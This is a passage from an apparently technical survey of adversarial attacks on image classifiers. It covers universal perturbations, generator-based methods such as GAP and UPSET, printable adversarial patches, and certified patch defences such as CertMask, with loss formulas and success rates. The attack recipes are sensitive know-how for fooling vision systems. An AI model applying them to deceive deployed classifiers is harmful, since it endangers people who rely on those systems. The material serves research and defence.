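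For images of the source class, the loss is the sum of two terms:

- max( f_c(x + d) − highest other logit, 0 ), which lowers the original class until it is no longer on top
- max( highest other logit − f_t(x + d), −D ), which raises the target class until it leads by D

The second term is DF-UAP's clamped loss, with D in place of κ. For images of other classes, the loss is again the cross-entropy for the class the classifier predicts for the clean image. Half of each batch comes from the source class and half from other classes. The algorithm makes 500 updates and limits the perturbation to 15/255.

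Benz and colleagues tried ten random pairs of classes on each of five data sets. The ranges below cover the average results for the different networks:

| Data set | Source images moved to the target | Other images moved to the target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6–81.7% | 18.8–24.7% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 78.3–86.7% | 1.2–1.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 94.2–95.9% | 26.6–30.6% |
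| YCB (household objects) | 99.5–99.8% | 27.5–31.9% |
| ImageNet | 73.2–77.2% | 13.7–17.6% |

The attack is most selective on traffic signs. For the two turn signs on VGG-16, it moved 89.0% of the source images and 0.2% of the others. Benz and colleagues suspect this is because images of the same sign vary little. The ImageNet figures for single pairs are rough because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so each image counts for two percentage points.

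Without the part of the loss that protects other classes, the attack on a ResNet-50 ImageNet network moved 98.0% of source-class images to the target, but it also moved 74.5% of images from other classes, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. A pattern optimised for a single class thus turned out to be an ordinary targeted universal perturbation, which is good evidence for the dominant-feature account and arguably more direct than the correlations.

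The attacker can trade some success for selectivity by increasing the weight on the part of the loss that protects other images. In one ImageNet test, doubling this weight cut the share of other images classified as the target from 21.4% to 9.0%, while success on the source class fell only from 94.0% to 90.0%. With a weight of ten, the attack stopped working altogether. Attacking three source classes at once was harder. On ImageNet, average success was 62.0% to 69.5%, and 20.8% to 28.7% of other images were also classified as the target.

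These results may make the attack look more discreet than it is. Of the other images, Benz and colleagues count only those that move to the target class, so their figures omit any that move to a third class. The accuracy measure used for class-discriminative perturbations would have included those images.

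## Training a neural network to produce the perturbation

The gradient methods described so far change the pixel values of the perturbation directly. An attacker can instead train a generator, a neural network that outputs the perturbation. *UPSET and ANGRI* (Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues, 2017) introduced a generator that produces one pattern for each target class. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis) described one that turns random noise into many different patterns. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAP, which can produce either a universal perturbation or a separate one for each image.

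### Optimising weights instead of pixels

Write G for the generator, θ for its weights, z for its input and S for a step that scales the output to fit the budget. The perturbation is d = S(G(z)), and the problem that all the algorithms share becomes:

minimise, over θ, the average over images x of L(f(x + S(G(z))), t)

The attacker still computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of d, then backpropagates it through the generator to θ and updates θ.

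When z is fixed, training the generator is only a change of variable, from pixels to network weights. A direct search can already reach every pattern within the budget, so the generator adds no new ones. But the optimization follows a different path, because each weight affects many pixels at once.

A made-up example shows how sharing weights between pixels changes a gradient step. A generator has two weights, a and b, and outputs two pixels, with pixel 1 equal to a and pixel 2 equal to a + b. The gradient of the target-class loss is −1.0 for pixel 1 and 0.2 for pixel 2. With a step size of 1, gradient descent directly on the pixels raises pixel 1 by 1.0 and lowers pixel 2 by 0.2. When the generator's weights are updated instead, the gradient is −0.8 for a (the sum of the two pixel gradients) and 0.2 for b, so a rises by 0.8 and b falls by 0.2. Pixel 1 therefore rises by 0.8 and pixel 2 by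 0.6, even though raising pixel 2 increases the loss. To a first approximation, the loss falls by 0.68, compared with 1.04 for the direct step.

The link between pixels slows the search here, but it could also help. Mini-batch gradients are noisy, and a generator that moves neighbouring pixels together would average out some of the noise. None of the three papers tests this.

### What the generator takes as input

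The generator's input determines whether its output is universal:

| Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed noise pattern | One universal perturbation | GAP, universal mode |
| New random noise each time | Many universal perturbations | Hayes and Danezis |
| A target class | One universal perturbation per class | UPSET |
| The image under attack | A different perturbation for each image | GAP, image-dependent mode |

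A pattern generated from random noise is universal because the attacker can draw the noise once and add the resulting pattern to every image. With an image-fed generator, the attacker has to see each image first and run the generator on it. Weng and colleagues use an image-fed generator by default in their experiments, so their generator results don't measure how well a fixed pattern works.

### UPSET: one network for all target classes

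UPSET stands for "Universal Perturbations for Steering to Exact Targets". Its generator R takes a target class t and returns a pattern R(t). Sarkar and colleagues multiply the pattern by 2, add it to the image and clip the result to the valid range. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the factor of 2 allows the pattern to turn a black pixel white. The attack has no tight limit on size, and instead relies on a penalty in the loss:

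loss = −log p + w · ‖R(t)‖₂²

where p is the classifier's probability for class t on the perturbed image and w is the weight of the penalty.

With w set to 0.06, UPSET had a targeted success rate of 90% to 97% on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. On MNIST, the rate was 70.5% and 73.0% on two convolutional networks and 56.3% on a fully connected one. These rates aren't comparable with results under a perturbation limit of 10/255, because UPSET could make its patterns much larger when that lowered the loss.

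The digits 0 and 1 were the hardest MNIST targets. As Sarkar and colleagues raised w, the generator stopped producing patterns for these two classes. They explain that it used its "visual loss budget" on the other classes instead. But the classes don't share a budget in the loss. Each pattern has its own penalty, which could produce the same result by itself. Suppose a blank pattern gives an average cross-entropy of 9 for the digit 0, and reducing it to 1 takes a pattern with a squared length of 200. The penalty is then 0.06 × 200 = 12, which is more than the reduction of 8 in cross-entropy, so the blank pattern has the lower loss. A fixed limit on pattern size avoids this problem because patterns within the limit receive no penalty.

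The same paper describes ANGRI, a generator that takes the image as input. It scored one to five percentage points higher than UPSET on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but lower on the fully connected MNIST network, at 53.9%. The comparison favored UPSET because Sarkar and colleagues trained ANGRI with a heavier penalty, 0.1. When they varied the penalty on MNIST, ANGRI needed smaller changes than UPSET to reach any success rate above about 60%.

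Training both methods requires knowledge of the classifier's internals, because the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the classifier. Sarkar and colleagues call them black-box attacks that need no such knowledge, but this is true only when the attacker uses the finished patterns on a different classifier from the one used in training.

### Many patterns from random noise

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a universal adversarial network. It takes 100 random numbers from a normal distribution as input. Five layers expand these into a small image-like grid, and three fully connected layers turn the grid into a pattern. For ImageNet, the last layer has 1,024 inputs and 150,528 outputs, so it alone contains about 154 million weights, roughly a thousand times the number of values in the perturbation.

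They scale the pattern to about a tenth of the budget at first and increase the scale whenever the loss stops falling. The targeted loss for one image is:

loss = max( log q − log p, −κ ) + α · ‖d‖

Here p is the probability of the target class, q is the highest probability of any other class, and α is 4. Softmax gives both probabilities the same denominator, so log q − log p equals the difference between the two logits. Apart from the size penalty and the value of κ, this is therefore the clamped loss that Zhang and colleagues used for DF-UAP in 2020. Hayes and Danezis set κ to 0, while Zhang and colleagues set it to 10. With κ at 0, an image stops contributing to the clamped loss as soon as it is classified as the target, which leaves no safety margin for new images.

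The ImageNet tests used an L-infinity budget of 10, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Hayes and Danezis report these results as error rates, but for targeted attacks they define success as the share of images classified as the target:

| Target class | Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 65.4% | 73.4% | 51.4% |
| Broccoli | 59.8% | 69.1% | 48.0% |
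| Stone wall | 53.3% | 58.7% | 44.7% |

Stone wall was the hardest target on all three networks. Hirano and Takemoto used the same three classes with an L2 budget and found that broccoli was the hardest on every network. So a target's difficulty seems to depend on the attack and the type of budget as well as the class. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis found that dogs and ships were harder targets than other classes on VGG-19, but not on ResNet-101 or DenseNet.

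They also tested whether producing many patterns makes each one weaker. In non-targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained one generator with a single fixed noise vector and another with new noise each time. These are the error rates that the two caused:

| Noise | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.1% | 85.9% | 76.0% |
| Random | 66.6% | 85.1% | 75.0% |

The differences are at most one point and don't all go the same way, so the variety has little effect on how well the attack works. The patterns also have a lot in common. Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of ImageNet patterns using an index of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. The score started low and rose during training, but never exceeded 0.8.

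### GAP's universal targeted mode

Poursaeed and colleagues use a fixed noise pattern for the universal mode of GAP. The targeted version works as follows:

1. Draw a noise pattern z the size of an image, with each value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Keep the same z throughout training.
2. Pass z through the generator to get a raw pattern.
3. Multiply the raw pattern by min(1, ε/‖G(z)‖), which shrinks the whole pattern if it exceeds the budget.
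4. Add the scaled pattern to the training images and clip each sum to the valid range of pixel values.
5. Feed the clipped images to the classifier, whose weights stay frozen, and read off the probabilities.
6. Calculate the loss for the target class.
7. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier, the addition and the scaling into the generator. Update the generator's weights and return to step 2.

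At the end, the attacker runs steps 2 and 3 once more, saves the pattern and can delete the generator.

Poursaeed and colleagues tried two existing architectures for turning one image into another. The U-Net shrinks its input and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The ResNet generator also shrinks and enlarges its input, but between the two steps it has a series of blocks that each add a correction to what they receive. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, and the team used it for their targeted attacks on ImageNet.

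Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) trains its generator with gradients from the frozen classifier. Despite its name, it has no discriminator, the second network that a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains alongside its generator to tell generated images from real ones. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to the attack loss, but the results were worse.

### The logarithm in GAP's loss

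GAP's loss for a targeted attack is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target class:

loss = log( −log p )

The extra logarithm can change how much influence each image has. It divides the usual derivative for the target's logit, 1 − p, by −log p:

| Target-class probability p | Cross-entropy | Logarithm of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
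| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An image already deep in the target class would then have about nine times as much influence as one far outside it, which is the reverse of what the attacker needs. This happens only if the attacker takes the logarithm of each image's loss separately. Taking the logarithm of the batch's average loss would rescale the whole gradient without changing the images' relative influence. Poursaeed and colleagues write the formula for a single image and don't specify whether to take the logarithm before or after averaging, so anyone who reimplements GAP has to choose.

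### GAP's results

Poursaeed and colleagues trained GAP against Inception v3 for ten randomly chosen target classes, with an L-infinity budget of 10. The average targeted success rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images was 52.0%. The four examples they illustrate had higher rates, with 74.1% for "soccer ball", 63.6% for "knot", 62.2% for "teapot" and 61.8% for "finch". If these four were among the ten, the other six averaged about 43%.

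The image-dependent mode averaged 89.1% over ten random classes on the same network with the same budget. It reached 95.0% for "knot" and 90.6% for "teapot", around 30 points more than the universal patterns achieved for those classes.

A generator that takes the image as input sometimes does worse than one that produces a universal perturbation. In non-targeted attacks on VGG16, the image-dependent mode had a fooling ratio of 80.8%, compared with 83.7% for the universal mode. Training evidently doesn't always find the best perturbations, since an image-dependent generator could in principle match a universal one by outputting the same pattern for every image.

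The type of budget affected how the patterns looked. Under an L2 budget of 2,000, a non-targeted pattern for VGG-16 had a bird-like shape in one corner. Under the L-infinity budget, the perturbation covered the whole image and changed each pixel by as much as the budget allowed. The targeted patterns resembled their target classes, which Hayes and Danezis also noticed in their golf ball perturbations.

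### Whether a generator finds better patterns

To find out what the generator contributes, a researcher could run the same loss on the same images for the same number of updates, once on the pixels and once through a generator with fixed noise. None of the three papers reports this experiment. Weng and colleagues come closest, since they trained both kinds of attack with the same losses, images and number of passes. These are some of their average fooling ratios for non-targeted attacks on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50:

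| Loss | Pixels, ImageNet | Generator, ImageNet | Pixels, COCO | Generator, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 96.11% | 95.59% | 95.56% | 96.07% |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | 87.93% | 87.77% | 85.44% | 85.87% |
| Cross-entropy away from the original class | 94.21% | 98.95% | 93.27% | 98.86% |
| Margin between logits | 88.25% | 97.91% | 77.50% | 96.72% |

They conclude that the two approaches do not differ significantly. That fits the first two losses but not the margin loss, where the generator was ahead by almost ten points with ImageNet images and 19 with COCO. However, their generator saw each image, so its lead may come from adapting to the image rather than from using a network, although this ability to adapt made almost no difference with the first two losses.

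Comparisons with older methods are mixed as well. In non-targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 2,000, GAP beat the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on VGG16 (93.9% against 90.3%) and VGG19 (94.9% against 84.5%), but did worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%). Hayes and Danezis report beating the same algorithm by 0.2 to 3.3 points on held-out ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget, but with an L2 budget their method did worse on two of the three networks.

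The one targeted comparison in these papers comes from semantic segmentation, the task on which Mummadi and colleagues ran their targeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues used the same target scene as an earlier method that builds a universal perturbation by adding up per-image ones. The table shows the share of pixels that the network assigned to the class in the target scene:

| Budget | GAP | Earlier method |
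|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% |

Differences of about a point for a single target don't favour either method. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues call the need for a generator a drawback and say that optimising the pixels directly can give better results. They weren't neutral, since some of them had developed DF-UAP, which optimises the pixels directly. Their comparison also changed both the loss and the method.

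### Speed, cost and the value of many patterns

Poursaeed and colleagues emphasise that their generator is fast. It produces a perturbation for Inception v3 in 0.28 milliseconds, while some per-image attacks take minutes, but this figure is for the image-dependent mode, not the universal one. Sarkar and colleagues say UPSET is very fast because applying its perturbation takes only an addition and a clipping step, but that is true of any universal perturbation, however long it took to compute.

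A generator could still save time if the attacker wanted many patterns. GAP's loss is defined for a single target, so each new target needs more training. UPSET handles all the classes in one training run, but its generator has only ten possible inputs, one per class, so it can produce only ten patterns. After saving those, the attacker no longer needs the network. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test UPSET on a problem with 1,000 classes. Storing a pattern for every ImageNet class would take 150.5 million numbers, slightly fewer than the weights in the last layer of Hayes and Danezis's generator.

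Training that generator took up to 150 passes over 40,000 images, or 6 million image gradients. That is 30 times as many as sPGD needed in Liu and colleagues' tests and nearly 190 times as many as DF-UAP. But Weng and colleagues trained their generator with only five passes over 20,000 images, the same as for their direct attacks. Each generator update still takes more computation than an update in a direct attack, because the gradient has to pass through a second network.

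Attacking several classifiers at once doesn't require a generator either. All three papers do this by adding up the classifiers' losses, and Liu and colleagues did the same while optimising the pixels directly. Poursaeed and colleagues, though, present it as something that generative models make possible.

A generator's remaining advantage is that it can produce diverse perturbations. Chaubey and colleagues argue that learning a distribution of perturbations helps researchers to understand a classifier's weaknesses and to train it to resist attacks. *NAG* (2017) encourages diversity by adding two different patterns to the same image and including a loss term that pushes the classifier's internal responses to them apart. In one demonstration, four of its patterns made GoogLeNet give the same image four different labels. Varied labels suit a non-targeted attack, but a targeted attack needs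 every pattern to produce the same label. An attacker who wants only a few different patterns may not need a generator, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five nearly unrelated ones by changing the order of their images.

Variety matters more to a defender, because a classifier trained against one fixed pattern may learn to resist only that pattern. Hayes and Danezis tested adversarial training against non-targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, alternately training a new generator against VGG-19 and retraining VGG-19 on the generator's perturbations. After each retraining, VGG-19 correctly classified nearly all of the latest perturbed images, but a new generator could attack it again. Over 20 rounds, the success of these new attacks fell by only 25%.

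More recent work also uses a generator for defence. *The Power of Many* (2025) trains a generator that takes an image as input against a classifier that gets new random weights at the start of every epoch, so that the generator can't specialise in one set of weights. It then freezes the generator and uses it to alter training images for other classifiers. The paper calls the perturbations universal because they don't depend on one classifier, but they still differ from image to image.

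## Visible patches confined to a small area

In a patch attack, the attacker may give pixels any value inside a small region but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. The patch is visible, but the attacker can print it as a sticker and put it in front of a camera. A faint pattern covering the whole image would be hard to reproduce this way.

### The patched image and its gradient

Let m be a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and let p hold the patch's pixel values. The patched image is:

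x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so x′ equals the patch where m is 1 and the original image where m is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for the patch is:

gradient with respect to p = m · (gradient of L(f(x′), t) with respect to x′)

In an invented example, an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the mask is (0, 1, 0). A patch value of 0.7 makes the patched image (0.2, 0.7, 0.9). If the gradient of the target-class loss at the patched image is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.1), multiplying it by the mask leaves (0, 0.3, 0). The attacker therefore lowers pixel 2 but can't change pixel 1, where a change would help most. Projection only has to keep the patch within the valid range of 0 to 1. Black and white pixels in the original image don't cause the problem that Jin and colleagues described, because the patch replaces the pixels it covers.

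An input image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels. A square patch covering two percent of the image has about 1,788 pixels and is about 42 pixels wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker chooses 5,292 values for a 42 by 42 patch, compared with 268,203 for a perturbation of the whole image.

One way to compare the two budgets is to add up the sizes of all the changes. A patch covering 10/255 of the image, or 3.9%, could match the total change of a full-image perturbation of 10/255, but only if every value under it switched from one extreme to the other. A 2% patch can make at most about half that total change, so it has to use its pixels more effectively. *Tutorial 10*, a lesson on adversarial attacks from the University of Amsterdam, suggests it could do so because most convolutional networks apply ReLU, a function that sets negative feature values to zero but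 has no upper limit. A patch can therefore drive one feature high enough to outweigh many others.

### Training a patch to survive placement

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a patch that an attacker could print, place anywhere in a scene and photograph. This attacker doesn't know the scene in advance, or how large the patch will appear and at what angle. Their method averages the loss over all of these unknowns:

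minimise, over p, the average over images x, positions l and transformations r of L(f(A(p, x, l, r)), t)

Here A is the operation that scales and rotates the patch according to r and pastes it into x at position l. The technique of averaging over random changes is called expectation over transformation. Other researchers had already used it to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassify from many angles. The algorithm runs as follows:

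1. Start with a blank patch.
2. Draw a batch of images, and choose a random size, rotation and position for each one.
3. Transform the patch and its mask accordingly, and paste the patch into each image.
4. Calculate the average cross-entropy for the target class.
5. Backpropagate through the classifier and the pasting operation, and change the patch's pixels to lower the loss.
6. Return to step 2 with new images and new placements.

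The gradient can pass through the rotation and scaling because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original.

The published notebook, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, uses a circular patch and rotates it by up to 22.5 degrees either way. The program picks the patch's diameter at random from 10% to 100% of the image's width, so the patch covers between 0.8% and 79% of the image, and more than a tenth of it about 70% of the time. An attacker who needs a small patch might do better by training only on small sizes, although according to a comment in the code, a very wide range worked well as a default.

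### Success rate and patch size

Brown and colleagues used "toaster" as the target and compared four kinds of patch on ImageNet networks:

- a patch built for one network and tested on that network
- a single patch built for five networks together and tested on all five
- a patch built for four networks and tested on the fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 test images. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, summarise the white-box results as about 90% success for a patch covering about 10% of the image, which is a circle about 107 pixels wide in a 299-pixel image. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, succeeded much less often. The control matters because a randomly placed patch will sometimes cover the main object, which could by itself change the prediction.

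Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch by giving it the outline of a peace sign and penalising its distance from a tie-dye pattern. As Karmon and colleagues read the results, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to reach a similar success rate.

*Tutorial 10* gives exact figures for a simpler version that varies only the patch's position. It attacks ResNet-34 with square patches on images of 224 by 224 pixels:

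| Target class | 32 × 32 (2.0% of the image) | 48 × 48 (4.6%) | 64 × 64 (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |

Patch size clearly affects the success rate more than the choice of target class does, and the differences between classes nearly disappear for the largest patches. But the success rates are probably too high. The tutorial's evaluation code tests each image four times, adding a patch each time without removing the earlier ones, so the tests use one, two, three and then four patches. If the published figures come from this code, the "2%" patches covered about 5% of the image on average.

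### The physical demonstration

In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a toaster patch, printed on a standard colour printer, on the table and took a new photograph, which VGG16 classified as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They recommend keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

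VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to build the patch, so this was a white-box attack. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app whose network they had not used. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that optimising the patch for printing might have made it more effective. They also describe trying it in a variety of real-world situations, which shows that a physical attack is possible, but they give no success rate for these trials.

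*REAP* (2023) tests patches on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, adjusting each patch for the sign's angle and lighting. The results suggest that patches may be less of a threat than researchers believed, and that success in simpler digital tests does not predict success under realistic conditions. Pasting a patch at random positions on ImageNet photographs is one such test.

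### LaVAN and the smallest effective patch

Karmon and colleagues had a different purpose. They did not try to make a printable patch. They wanted to know how little of an image an attacker has to change, and whether an attack can succeed without covering the main object. Their method, LaVAN (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), uses a 42 by 42 square on Inception v3, usually in a corner. For an image whose original class is s, the attack solves:

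maximise, over p, f_t(x′) − f_s(x′)

So the loss raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's logit. The paper's pseudocode reverses the sign of the update, which would do the opposite, but the formula and the description agree. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defending against such attacks, gives the same formula, including the sign.

The description is less clear about which class the attack lowers, since it sometimes refers to the highest-scoring class instead of the original one. Once the target has the highest score, lowering the highest-scoring class would make the two gradients cancel, and the patch would stop improving, possibly well short of the 90% confidence that Karmon and colleagues required. Lowering the original class avoids this, and so does lowering the highest-scoring class other than the target, which is what DF-UAP's clamped loss does.

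The first patches were each built for a single image and position. Each run stopped when the target class's probability reached 90% or after 10,000 steps. These patches are not universal. Shifting one by a single pixel restored the original prediction with high confidence. Moving one to another image also failed, unless a border of pixels from the original image was moved with it.

The universal version chooses a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. It stops when the target's probability has been at least 90% for 30 steps in a row. This criterion is less strict than it sounds, because a patch that meets that threshold on only 83% of random draws would be expected to produce such a run by luck within about 1,600 steps.

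Karmon and colleagues built universal patches for 14 target classes and tested each on 100 new images. They also distinguished between patches with valid pixel values and patches with unrestricted values, which no image file or camera could produce:

| Test | Universal? | Target has at least 90% probability | Target is the top class | Original class is no longer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unrestricted values | No | 79% | 91% | 98% |
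| New images, bottom-right corner, unrestricted values | Yes | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| New images, bottom-right corner, valid values | Yes | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| New images, positions across the image, unrestricted values | Yes | 83% | not reported | 97% |

(The single-image figures are approximate. The paper gives 79% of 110 attempts in one place and 75 out of 100 in another.)

The 74.1% result, obtained with valid pixel values, is the most relevant to a real attacker. Nearly all the images whose prediction changed were classified as the target class, whereas full-image perturbations often cause many images to be classified as other wrong classes.

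With unrestricted values, the target class reached 90% probability at 83% of positions on average, but only 43% of the time in the bottom-right corner. A patch elsewhere may cover part of the main object, which removes evidence for the original class. Pixels in a corner also overlap with fewer of the network's filters. An average over all positions therefore overstates how well the attack works when the patch stays off the object.

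Success also varied with the target class and the original class. With valid pixel values, the average probability of "baseball" was above 0.9 for most original classes, while that of "volcano" was usually below 0.2. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than one that depends on overall shape. Almost no patch worked well on images of academic gowns, where even "baseball" had an average probability of only 0.18. But the test set had only 100 images across dozens of classes, so each of these class results is based on very few images.

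LaVAN's patch covered 2% of the image, compared with 10% for Brown and colleagues' patch, but its success rate was 74.1% rather than about 90%. The two methods also used different losses and placements. LaVAN's patches didn't have to survive rotation, resizing or printing, which probably explains part of the difference in size.

### Whether the patch is the most salient object

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most salient.

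Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by repairing patched images. They took gradient steps over the whole image until the network again predicted the original class, then found the 42 by 42 square that had changed most. They repeated the test with steps away from the target class. The most-changed square overlapped with the patch in only 0.13% to 0.5% of cases for patches with unrestricted values, and in 0.6% to 5.4% for patches with valid values. A square placed at random would overlap with a corner patch about 2.7% of the time.

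They conclude that the network doesn't treat the patch as especially salient. But the test measures where a small change would most easily restore the correct prediction, which may not be where the wrong prediction came from. If a patch drives a feature far above its normal range, small changes to the patch may do little, and strengthening the original object may work better. So the result is compatible with Brown and colleagues' explanation.

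### Finding the patch or limiting its influence

Because the patch covers only one region, a defender can try to remove that region or stop any single region from deciding the result. *Local Gradients Smoothing* takes the first approach, suppressing areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi finds areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. It then fills them in with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images.

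An attacker who knows the defence can account for it when building the patch, for example by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *CertMask* that defences without formal guarantees often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Ready-made patches, such as those *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides for testing classifiers, can't expose this weakness because they weren't designed to get past a particular defence.

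Some defences use a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, then limit how much each feature can contribute to a class's score. This can guarantee that a small patch won't change the prediction. In an invented example, 100 regions each add between 0 and 1 to the score of every class, and the totals are 60 for "banana" and 20 for "toaster". A patch that touches nine regions can lower "banana" to no less than 51 and raise "toaster" to no more than 29, so it can't change the prediction. Without the limit, a single region could add 1,000 to the score for "toaster".

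The disadvantage of restricting a network to small regions is that it can't use an object's overall shape. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, Clipped BagNet, one such network, correctly classifies only 49.5% of clean ImageNet images, while the undefended networks reach 80% to 85%.

### Certified defences that use masks

Masking lets the defender keep an ordinary network. The defender covers part of the image with a blank rectangle, classifies the result, and repeats this with the rectangle in many positions. If one rectangle hides the whole patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the patch has no effect on that prediction. The defender then has to decide which prediction to trust.

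PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, does this by adding a second mask to images that are already masked. The number of predictions can therefore grow with the square of the number of masks. CertMask uses a single round and arranges the masks so that at least k of them cover every possible patch position. These are Lyu and colleagues' results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of images for which the defence claims to prove that no patch of the given size can change the correct prediction:

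| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.1–84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| CertMask, ResNet | 81.7–81.9% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.8–84.1% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.4–81.7% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchGuard, better of two versions | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
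| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

These figures cover every kind of misclassification, so they are stricter than a defence against one target class would need to be.

CertMask's single round still takes a lot of computation. A mask 48 pixels wide fully hides a patch 32 pixels wide only if the patch's position falls within a range of about 16 pixels. To cover every position in a 224-pixel image once, the defender needs 14 × 14 = 196 masks. Lyu and colleagues cover each position six times, three times across and twice down, which by their formula takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and the network must classify a separate version of the image for each one.

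The guarantee also seems to have a gap, because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch but not that the vote gives the right answer. When the predictions disagree and one class has exactly k votes, CertMask returns that class, on the assumption that those votes came from the k images where a mask hid the patch. But the patch remains at least partly visible in the other 1,170 images and can influence their predictions. With k = 6, if six of those images were classified as "sea lion" and all the rest correctly, CertMask would return "sea lion" despite 1,170 votes for the correct class. Such a vote may be hard for an attacker to arrange, but a certificate has to hold in the worst case.

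Two of the reported results are also hard to reconcile. Certified accuracy with a vision transformer is about 62% when the masks are 120 pixels wide, but 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide, which need larger masks. CertMask's lead over PatchCleanser therefore needs independent confirmation.

CertMask's certificate, even if sound, covers only one rectangular patch of a known size. The table does not include patches covering 10% of the image, like those of Brown and colleagues, and an attacker could also use two patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence for vision transformers against several patches at once.

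### Patches against vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. Softmax turns the match scores between tokens into these weights. The network classifies the image from an extra class token, which attention updates in the same way.

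Softmax can give one token almost all the weight. If 195 tokens have a match score of 0 and one has a score of 10, that token gets 99% of the weight. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes patches as exploiting this to draw attention to themselves and control the class token. A convolutional network combines information more gradually, from neighbouring regions outwards.

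Recent attacks confirm that vision transformers are vulnerable, though to very different degrees. *Vision Transformers* (2025) applies patch techniques developed for convolutional networks to four transformers that decide whether a picture contains a person. The success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, depending on how each network had been pre-trained. This task has only two classes, so it is much easier than a targeted attack on ImageNet. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) cites a success rate of up to 97.1% on the transformer ViT-B/16 for G-Patch, an earlier method that uses a generator to produce universal patches. The paper's own targeted patches aren't universal, because its generator takes the image as input.

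Defenders can also inspect an image token by token. STRAP-ViT turns each token into a probability distribution and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much it differs from the average distribution for clean images at the same position. It then alters the tokens that differ most, using a random combination of operations that cap extreme values, shrink the whole token or flatten its peaks. The defence needs no retraining.

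Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that altering the tokens covering half of a patch was enough to make it ineffective. A 32 by 32 patch aligned with the token grid fills four tokens, so the defence, STRAP-ViT, has to find only two of them. A misaligned patch can touch as many as nine. They tested STRAP-ViT against four attacks, including LaVAN and the patch of Brown and colleagues, and report accuracy within 2–3% of that on clean images.

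This defence has no certificate, so its value depends on how well it withstands attackers who know about it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose random operations so that an attacker couldn't train a patch to survive them. An attacker could still try averaging over those operations during training, as Brown and colleagues did with random changes to make their patches robust to rotation and resizing. The attacker could also try adding a loss penalty that keeps the patch's tokens close to the clean average, so that the defence alters other tokens instead.

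## Perturbations built on one model and used on another

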